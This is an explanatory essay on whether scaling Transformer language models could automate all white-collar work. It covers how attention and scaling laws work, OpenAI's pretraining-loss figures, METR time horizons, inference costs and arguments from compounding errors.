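# Can Scaling Transformer Language Models Alone Automate All White-Collar Work?

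## What "scaling alone" and "full white-collar automation" mean

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Almost all large language models use the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Since about 2020, developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means building bigger networks and training them with more data and computation. Some researchers expect that enough scaling will produce systems that do all the work people now do at a computer. Others believe that these models lack something scaling cannot supply, such as lasting memory or an internal model of the world. The two sides often use "scaling" and "automation" in different senses, and distinguishing those senses resolves some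 of the disagreement.

### How a Transformer language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or, such as when a word is rare, pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position in the text draws on the positions before it, and another step that transforms each position's vector separately.

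An example is the unfinished sentence "The auditor returned the invoice because it was", with each word treated as one token. At the word "it", the vector at first encodes little more than that the word is a pronoun. From that vector the network computes a query, which encodes what kind of information would be useful at this position. For "it" and every earlier word, the network also computes a key, which it compares with the query, and a value, which holds the content that the word can pass on. Each word's score is the dot product of the query and that word's key, divided by a constant. In this example, with invented numbers, "invoice" scores 4, "auditor" 2, "returned" 1 and each of the other four words 0. The network raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights add up to 100%. "Invoice" then gets a weight of 79%, "auditor"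 11%, "returned" 4% and the other four words 6% between them. The network mixes the values in these proportions and adds the mixture to the vector at "it", which now mostly carries information about an invoice. In a later layer, the word "was" can draw on "it" and so receive that information indirectly. Real models run many attention steps side by side in each layer, and the rules for which word draws on which come from training rather than from a programmer.

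At the last position, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "because it was", a good model gives "unsigned" or "wrong" a fairly high probability and "hungry" a very low one. Training by next-token prediction compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in the text, then adjusts the network's weights slightly to give that token a higher probability. The weights are the numbers that determine what the network computes, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

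Researchers measure the result by log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. This is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in text it had not seen. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a log-perplexity of 1.39, and one that gave 50% would have 0.69. To write text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

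A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Information specific to a task, such as the contract under review, the user's instructions, and the model's own earlier output, has to be in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a window of 128,000 tokens to a book of about 300 pages and notes that windows of more than a million tokens are appearing. It also points out that information in the context window is not transferred back into the weights. A model can pick up a company's house style from a few examples in the window and apply it well, but when the session ends, the examples are gone and the weights are unchanged. Standard models lack continual learning, the ability to acquire new knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones.

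### How companies build a current system

Pretraining is the first and broadest phase, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes most of what follows pretraining as ways of drawing out abilities already latent in the pretrained model.

After that comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward good outcomes. At first, people provided most of the rewards by marking the answers they preferred. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, describes a newer form, RL with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks such as programming or mathematical proof where a computer can check the answer. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI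 co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, in the simple version, the model may take hundreds of thousands of steps to reach a solution, and the grade on that solution becomes the training signal for every step. This uses a lot of computation for a small amount of learning. The two phases are not sharply separated, and The Decoder reported in May 2025 that Pachocki doubts they should count as separate stages at all.

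Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before it replies runs the whole network 10,000 extra times, with its weights unchanged, and can use each intermediate result in the next step. Charlie Snell argues in a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, that inference compute is needed because pretraining alone improves performance on the hardest reasoning tasks far too slowly for it to become adequate at any practical size. Snell adds that broad improvement still requires more pretraining, so inference compute only supplements it.

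Scaffolding is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet program, and runs it in a loop. The model outputs a command, and the software executes it, places the result in the context window and calls the model again. A model in such a loop is called an agent. Because the context window does not carry over between sessions, many scaffolds also include external memory, a store of notes or files that the agent writes to and later reads back into its window.

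### Narrow scaling, wide scaling and scaffolding

Scaling in the narrow sense means only larger pretraining runs. In the wide sense, it also includes more RL and more inference compute, with the same architecture and nothing added outside the model. A scaled model with scaffolding falls outside both definitions because it also relies on tools, files and stored notes.

Much of the argument over whether scaling had "died" came from confusing the narrow and wide senses of the term. In autumn 2024, journalists reported that larger models no longer brought worthwhile gains, and when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, many observers took its disappointing performance as confirmation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, shows that these reports concerned pretraining. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in summer 2025,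 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Developers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and they lacked the chips for a training run a hundred times larger.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar history from the log-perplexity figures that OpenAI has since published. On his reading, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and nearly all the progress in that period came from later training and the move to models that reason at length. So in 2025 people could correctly say either that scaling had stalled or that it was working as well as ever, depending on whether they meant pretraining alone or included later training and reasoning. Even the claim that pretraining had stalled now looks outdated, since Mowshowitz sees pretraining improving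 again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large gain by GPT-6.2. Log-perplexity does not measure the wider kind of progress. Pachocki concedes, in a passage quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, that long reasoning drastically raises a model's capabilities but leaves its perplexity unchanged.

Sutskever uses "scaling" narrowly, which can make him seem to reject more than he does. He told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 were the age of scaling, that a further hundredfold increase would make a difference but not transform everything, and that research now matters again. He was speaking mainly of the pretraining recipe. Of the growing sums that companies spend on RL, he said, "I wouldn't even call it scaling." Someone who does call it scaling could accept his account of the past few years and count it as a success for scaling. The disagreement is not only about the word, however, because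 Sutskever also holds that current models generalise dramatically worse than people do, and he does not expect size alone to fix that.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is harder to classify. Transformer quotes him as saying that existing techniques might scale up to artificial general intelligence (AGI) "with some innovation", and that there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Scaling that needs some innovation is not scaling alone, though how much innovation still counts as "scaling" is a matter of taste.

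The boundary between wide scaling and scaffolding is also blurry. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Context-Folding, a method that trains agents to split off a subtask, work through it and replace the intermediate steps with a short summary. RL puts that skill into the weights, but the skill is operating a tool outside them. Taken literally, "scaling alone" describes a model that can only emit text, so a person would have to open the files and send the emails. Hardly anyone defends that version of full automation. The serious dispute is over how much the scaffold has to do, from just carrying out commands to holding most of the system's memory of the job.

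### Tasks, jobs and full automation

Full white-collar automation means that AI systems do every task in every mainly non-physical occupation without needing a human to finish the work. Most published figures on AI and work concern something weaker.

The weakest common claim is that AI speeds up tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of how workers rate AI output on tasks from their own jobs, started with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET, a database of American occupations, and kept the 11,768 (62.6%) on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. An employee who saves 10% on a ten-hour task still spends nine hours on it, so 62.6% is not the share of work that AI can take over. The study also didn't measure the time workers saved; it used GPT-4 as a classifier to estimate which tasks met the 10% threshold and should be included in the survey.

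A stronger claim is that AI can do most tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in a review of definitions by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is more exact. It requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even this demanding standard falls short of full automation.

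A job with a 40-hour week might consist of 20 two-hour tasks, 18 of which a system does better than an excellent professional. Because the system does 90% of the tasks, the job passes the institute's test, but it still needs a person for four hours a week. If ten people hold this job and their employer can pool the remaining work, it adds up to 40 hours, or one person's week. Nine of the ten positions could then disappear, even though the system cannot do all of any one of them. Large job losses are therefore possible without full automation and do not prove that it is near.

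The score of 18 out of 20 also doesn't show what the other two tasks involve. One might be a long reconciliation of accounts in which the system loses track of its work after some hours, a problem that more RL could plausibly fix. The other might be handling a client whose unwritten preferences a person learns over several years. If the system fails at that task because its weights do not change in use, a larger model with fixed weights may have the same problem.

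Economic models tend to settle this by assumption. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks tasks by complexity, which it suggests measuring by the computation a machine needs to do them, and assumes that automation moves up the ranking over time. If there is a most complex task, automation passes it after a finite time and is then complete. This is a reasonable way to study wages, and the model shows that they can change dramatically before every task is automated. But it assumes that the last tasks differ from the earlier ones only in degree, which many critics of scaling deny.

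The word "does" also leaves the success rate unspecified. A system that gets each task right 95% of the time, with independent errors, completes 20 tasks without a mistake only 36% of the time, and someone has to find the mistakes. This is why researchers always state a success rate when they measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

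Surveys of AI researchers have used the strictest definitions, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when all occupations are fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs for which being human is a qualification, such as jury service. Both definitions include the work of surgeons and truck drivers, so they require more than white-collar automation.

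In the latest round of the series, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, respondents gave even odds of machines doing every task by 2042 and of every occupation being automatable by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. One would expect the two dates to be close, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The researchers who ran the survey say the reason for the 56-year gap is unclear. The gap is a reason not to treat a forecast about tasks as a forecast about jobs.

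### The main positions

Four answers to the question recur in the debate.

- Scaling suffices: more pretraining, RL and inference compute will close the remaining gaps. Pachocki's view that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better pretraining lies close to this.
- Scaling plus external memory suffices: the weights can stay fixed, provided that scaffolds store and retrieve what an agent needs to know about its job.
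- Learning in the weights is needed: Patel, for one, gives the lack of continual learning as his first reason for expecting slower progress than many people at the leading companies do.
- A different architecture is needed: Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to build on a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts abstract representations where a language model predicts words.

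These positions can overlap, since a new architecture may enable a model to learn in its weights. Some researchers fit none of them well. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, objects more to the training data than to the network. The publication Transformer reports that he has raised over $1 billion for a company whose systems are meant to learn from their own experience without imitating human text. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, wants to combine language models with explicit symbolic reasoning because he doubts that the models can invent truly new concepts on their own.

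The positions are also about different things. LeCun's best-known statement is that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI, while Cao worries about scientific invention. Even if either is right, a scaled model with good scaffolding could still learn to do the work of an insurance office, where few tasks require a new concept. Conversely, a model might outdo every mathematician and still be unable to keep track of one client's affairs for a year.

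## Measured scaling curves: prediction error, task length and benchmark scores

People who believe that scaling suffices start from a regularity in pretraining: as models and their training data grow, log-perplexity falls along a smooth curve. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known formula for it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

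L is the log-perplexity, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. A/N^a is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the error due to limited data. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because writers make choices that nobody could predict from the text so far.

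Hoffmann's team estimated both exponents at roughly 0.3. Ten to the power of 0.3 is about 2, so ten times more weights halve the first error term and ten times more data halve the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a log-perplexity of 1.0, of which 0.6 is the floor, 0.2 comes from size and 0.2 from data. Making the model ten times bigger lowers the total to 0.9, and adding ten times more data lowers it to 0.8. A second tenfold increase in both gives 0.7, and a third gives 0.65. Training compute grows roughly with N times D, so each tenfold increase in both takes about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Increasing size alone would never bring the total below 0.8. The constants apply to one architecture and training recipe, and a better recipe changes them.

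### The plateau dispute and OpenAI's figures

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collects the press reports of late 2024 about disappointing pretraining runs. According to The Information, OpenAI's Orion, the intended successor to GPT-4, beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Gemini fell short of Google's expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was running late. Sutskever is the best-known researcher to conclude that scaling up pretraining no longer transforms what models can do.

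The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a different account, writing that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as expected but that Anthropic kept it in-house to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This made commercial sense because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. Hardware was another limit. Transformer cites an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that a run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would occupy 800,000 Nvidia H100 chips for months, when OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which Josh You considers unrealistic.

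Outsiders could not settle the matter, because a disappointing product could mean either that prediction error had stopped falling at the rate the scaling law predicts, or that it had fallen at that rate without users noticing much. Only the companies had the figures, and OpenAI published its own on 22 November 2026.

OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Because these gains compound with each token, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 gives an average passage of 100 tokens about three million times the probability that GPT-4 gives it.

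In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Their fit leaves out an unreleased internal model.

The "seven times" figure depends heavily on the slow years. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, as much as the first line shows over three and a half years, so that line averages one early drop with a long, nearly flat stretch. Compared with the early drop, 2026 looks fast but not unprecedented.

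OpenAI's pretraining stalled after GPT-4, then began improving again while the company was still building on the same basic method. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as support for his earlier argument that pretraining was still improving but had become boring next to RL. His title fits 2026 better than the two years before it. GPT-4.5 is an exception to the stall. Mowshowitz notes that it scores about the same as GPT-5.5, a much later model. GPT-4.5's unusually large training run seems to have lowered prediction error about as much as the scaling law predicts, but users were still disappointed.

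Models still improved greatly during the flat stretch. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizons for software tasks at a 50% success rate. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes. GPT-5.2's was about six hours, roughly ninety times as long, though its log-perplexity was close to GPT-4's. RL, inference compute and scaffolding must account for most of that gain. Advocates of scaling in the wide sense can claim the gains from RL and inference compute, but the period gives almost no support to the narrow version of the thesis.

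### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI's test data are a held-out sample of its own code, so the error on them is weak evidence of how well the models predict a legal letter or a nurse's case notes. Raschka says some pretraining gains may come from choosing how much code to include in the training data. If OpenAI raised the share of code in 2026, the error on code would have fallen faster than the error on other text.

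OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures do not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut the same code into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If GPT-4 cuts a file into 1,000 tokens with an average error of 0.91 per token, its total error is 910. A later model that predicts the file equally well but cuts it into 950 tokens would average 0.96. An uncorrected change would therefore hide progress after GPT-4 and make the plateau look flatter than it was. It could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

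Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on the economics of AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks scores from different labs can't be compared directly, and that researchers at Google DeepMind point out that a low score does not prove accuracy.

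In a list of the metric's limits that Mint reprints, Pachocki adds that nobody knows where its floor is. Progress on the metric will slow as models approach that floor, but he expects each smaller gain to bring a larger jump in intelligence. If he is right, which is possible, the metric is hard to use as evidence against scaling, because a flattening curve could mean either that scaling is failing or that the models are close to perfect prediction.

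### Bigger models or better methods

The drop in 2026 supports "scaling alone" only if more compute caused it. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published one. The scaling law gives a rough estimate of the compute needed, assuming exponents of 0.3 and equal growth in model size and data. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 with an unchanged recipe would take about 80 times more compute if the floor is at 0.6, or about 7 times if it is at 0.3. Earlier GPT generations each used about a hundred times more compute than the last, so scale alone could in principle explain the drop in either case, though this doesn't show that it did.

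In a footnote described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI automating research.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous user of the LessWrong forum, suggests a possible explanation for the break. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model with the internal name Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its pretraining problems solved and a lot of unused computing capacity, the company could then train several larger models in quick succession. gw calls this the null hypothesis and faults Cotra, Denain and Cunningham for leaving it out. The account is a guess from public information, but it fits the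 timing and explains the break without a new cause. It also implies that part of the speed was a one-time gain from catching up.

Separating the effect of scale from the effect of methods may be impossible in principle. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that are worth using only in large training runs. His example is mixture of experts, a variant of the Transformer in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. In his made-up numbers, it makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If a company adopts such a method and enlarges its run at the same time, there is no single correct way to divide the improvement between the method and the scale.

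On this evidence, the 2026 figures support the view that Transformers will become much more capable with continued research, but give much weaker support to the stricter claim that companies could have stopped developing new methods in 2023 and only bought more chips.

### The mathematics results

OpenAI links progress in mathematical research to lower log-perplexity. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki writes that the company had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and that groundbreaking results began to arrive after an upgrade to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Anthropic has made a larger claim, reported by Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to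 76,000.

Those are lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A Lean proof requires much less trust in Anthropic than a written one, because anyone who has the files can run the check. Mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions. Until people outside the company have publicly confirmed both, "claimed proof" is the safer description.

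Even if fully confirmed, these results would be weaker evidence about pretraining than Pachocki's account suggests, because the models also reason at length and mathematics is unusually well suited to RL with verifiable rewards. Very few office tasks have an automatic checker. But the results are evidence against a general limit on what Transformers can work out, so a sceptic about office automation now needs a more specific argument.

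### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is closer to work than log-perplexity is, because it counts finished tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and records how often it succeeds. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve, as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes. One way to write the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This is the time a person would need for the task, and the model itself may work for a much shorter or longer time.

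The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the required success rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives a 50% horizon of up to 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours at 80%. Both values fit the formula with k = 1. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes. That estimate is an extrapolation into the least certain part of the curve. Marcus complains that nobody has data for 95% or 99%, although reliability is what matters in a job.

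METR's task set is also becoming too easy for the newest models, because a test can only put an upper limit on a model's ability if it contains tasks the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and Lee notes that METR estimates its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When Mythos followed, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that it had "broken" the graph. Marcus replies that this is true only at the 50% success level and that plenty of room remains at 80%. He has a point, but extending the graph would require long tasks that the set lacks, whichever success rate is used.

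Below the ceiling, time horizons have grown quickly. *METR Time Horizons* reports that they at first doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, and that models from 2024 and 2025 suggest a doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Whether the faster pace can last depends on its cause. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* proposes that companies were quickly raising RL compute from very little to about the level of pretraining. If so, RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute once it has caught up, and the speedup would have put progress less than a year ahead of the older trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* adds that returns may diminish when a company applies more and more RL to the same pretrained model. Both worries were reasonable in 2025, but the better pretrained models of 2026 have eased the second, at least for now.

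Marcus makes a different objection, that much of the recent improvement probably came from code interpreters, verification and other software around the model. If so, the graph measures models with scaffolding and is weak evidence for scaling in either sense. The graph alone cannot show whether he is right, because it combines the effects of everything developers changed.

Witkin thinks the tasks themselves are the main weakness. METR acknowledges that a computer can score every task, that no task involves other agents, and that few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. These limitations appear to matter a great deal in real work. Naam estimates that AI systems reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, while the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

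Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, but the published numbers point to a similar result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that take four to eight. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through those two rates, reaches 80% success at about 15 minutes and 50% at a little over two hours. These lengths are far apart because success on real work falls slowly as tasks get longer, and many short tasks fail too. By the same estimates, the agents are improving fast, having succeeded on only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

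### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical method resembles the one used for IQ scores. A model gets a high score if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark's difficulty is estimated from how all the models do on it. The index covers more than programming and has no fixed maximum. However, the size of a point depends on the statistical method, so a rise from 140 to 150 may not reflect the same gain in ability as a rise from 150 to 160.

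Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. By that rule, the interval spans more than one doubling of the time horizon.

The best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of RL. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures and found no acceleration in the one based on WeirdML V2 results. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that RL has not focused on such conditions. If so, RL has mainly improved models at the kinds of work developers train them on, and an office trying to automate an unusual job may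 see slower improvement than the index implies.

There may have been a second acceleration, at Anthropic. METR's investigators estimated that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). They also estimated that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the difference. Mowshowitz finds this unsurprising in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the key findings.

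The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. When the scores are separated by company, the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's scores showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company doubled its pace once, and Anthropic may have done so later because it started large-scale RL for reasoning a year after OpenAI. The public scores are too sparse to show which explanation is right. The difference matters because adopting large-scale RL is a gain from wide scaling that a company gets only once, whereas AI-driven research could keep producing better methods, which would go beyond scaling in any sense.

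### What RL and inference compute cost

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, with two charts of its accuracy on a mathematics competition, one plotted against training compute and the other against inference compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord warns that many people misread these charts. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute. If accuracy rises by 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a 40% success rate costs $1 per problem, then 50% costs $10, 60% costs $100 and 70% costs $1,000. On the chart, this is a straight line that looks like steady progress. A company pays for extra training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference again on every task.

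According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year. A company can justify that for people whose work is worth millions to it, but not for a clerk who costs $300 a day, unless the clerk's job needs far less computation or the price falls.

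The price of a given level of ability has fallen before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed Claude 3.0 Opus on a number of benchmarks at a fifth of the price, as Understanding AI notes. The relevant comparison is therefore between how quickly a fixed ability gets cheaper and how quickly the cost rises as users ask for longer tasks and fewer mistakes.

METR has begun to measure cost directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved nothing beyond random noise, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus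 4.8 about 1.5%, and the estimated horizons ran from $0 to $3,300. METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain, and the newest models may do better. The agents made quick, cheap gains at first, but additional money then bought less improvement from them than from people.

### From a score to a finished job

None of these measures comes with a threshold for when a model can do a job. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity. He expects more to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, but according to Free Press Journal, OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A forecaster can extend the curve to 0.68 with some confidence, but has no basis for saying that payroll administration can be automated at that point.

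A model's time horizon does not translate directly into the ability to do a job, even though both are measured in hours, because a year in a job is not one 2,000-hour task. Lee points out that workplace tasks connect to other tasks and involve other people, that it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did it well. An insurance claims handler might never face a single task longer than an afternoon, yet a model with a horizon of several days could still fail at the job because it does not remember what the handler agreed with a repair shop in March.

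## Formal arguments about the limits of next-token prediction

Extrapolating from rising scores cannot show whether they will level off before full automation, so some critics argue from how language models work instead. If writing one token at a time makes failure on long tasks inevitable, or if next-token training cannot teach certain kinds of planning, then scaling will not help. The mathematics in these arguments is mostly sound, but the premises often do not describe the systems that companies now run.

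### Compounding errors

LeCun made the best-known argument at a New York University event in 2023, and the trade publication PPC Land quotes the slide. It assumes that each token has the same probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and that errors at different tokens are independent. It also needs the text never to get back to a correct answer after an error. The first token is then right with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)^2, and an answer of n tokens with probability

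P = (1 − e)^n

If the per-token error rate e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time. An answer of 1,000 tokens, less than two pages of English, is right about once in 23,000 attempts. Halving e only doubles the length a model can write with the same chance of being right. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* restates the argument's further claim that teaching a model to recover from mistakes would require an enormous collection of model mistakes with human corrections, which is unlikely ever to exist. The post replies that writing token by token is not the cause of the problem.

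Reasoning models now write 10,000 tokens of working and often reach the right answer. The formula requires an error rate of about one in 14,000 tokens for even a 50% chance of that. Error rates have fallen a great deal, but the formula's premises are also too strict. A business letter has many acceptable wordings, so an unexpected token is often not an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. A reasoning model can also correct a mistake in its working and still reach the right answer. RL encourages this because it trains the model on its own attempts, including their mistakes. Where a computer can grade the result, RL provides much of the practice in recovering from errors that LeCun's argument treats as unobtainable.

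Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round. If p is the accuracy of each step and s the success rate someone requires for the whole task, the longest feasible task has

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a model can do 69 steps with a 50% chance of success. At 99.9% it can do 693, and at 99.99% about 6,900. On a test of single steps, the move from 99% to 99.9% looks like a negligible gain, yet it makes the feasible task ten times longer. The formula behind LeCun's pessimism therefore also predicts rapid growth in task length for as long as the error rate keeps falling by a constant factor.

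Sinha and colleagues also tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model already had the knowledge and the plan, so it only had to carry out the steps. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

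Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made at turn 100. The errors were therefore not independent, and this dependence made the results worse than LeCun's formula predicts. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to continue text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion weights performed well with long error-free histories but still made more errors when the history contained errors.

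Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering did not become more error-prone, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. In a second test, models had to do many look-ups and additions in one turn. Leading models that answered directly could not get past six steps, while GPT-5 with reasoning completed 2,176 at 80% accuracy, or about one error per 10,000 steps if the error rate is constant. On this evidence, larger pretraining runs alone do not stop errors from leading to more errors, but RL and inference compute can. The task is artificial, though, and Sinha and colleagues warn that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

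### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar idea to METR's time-horizon data. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, calls this a constant hazard. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

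P = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting P to 80% gives a length of 0.32 times h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

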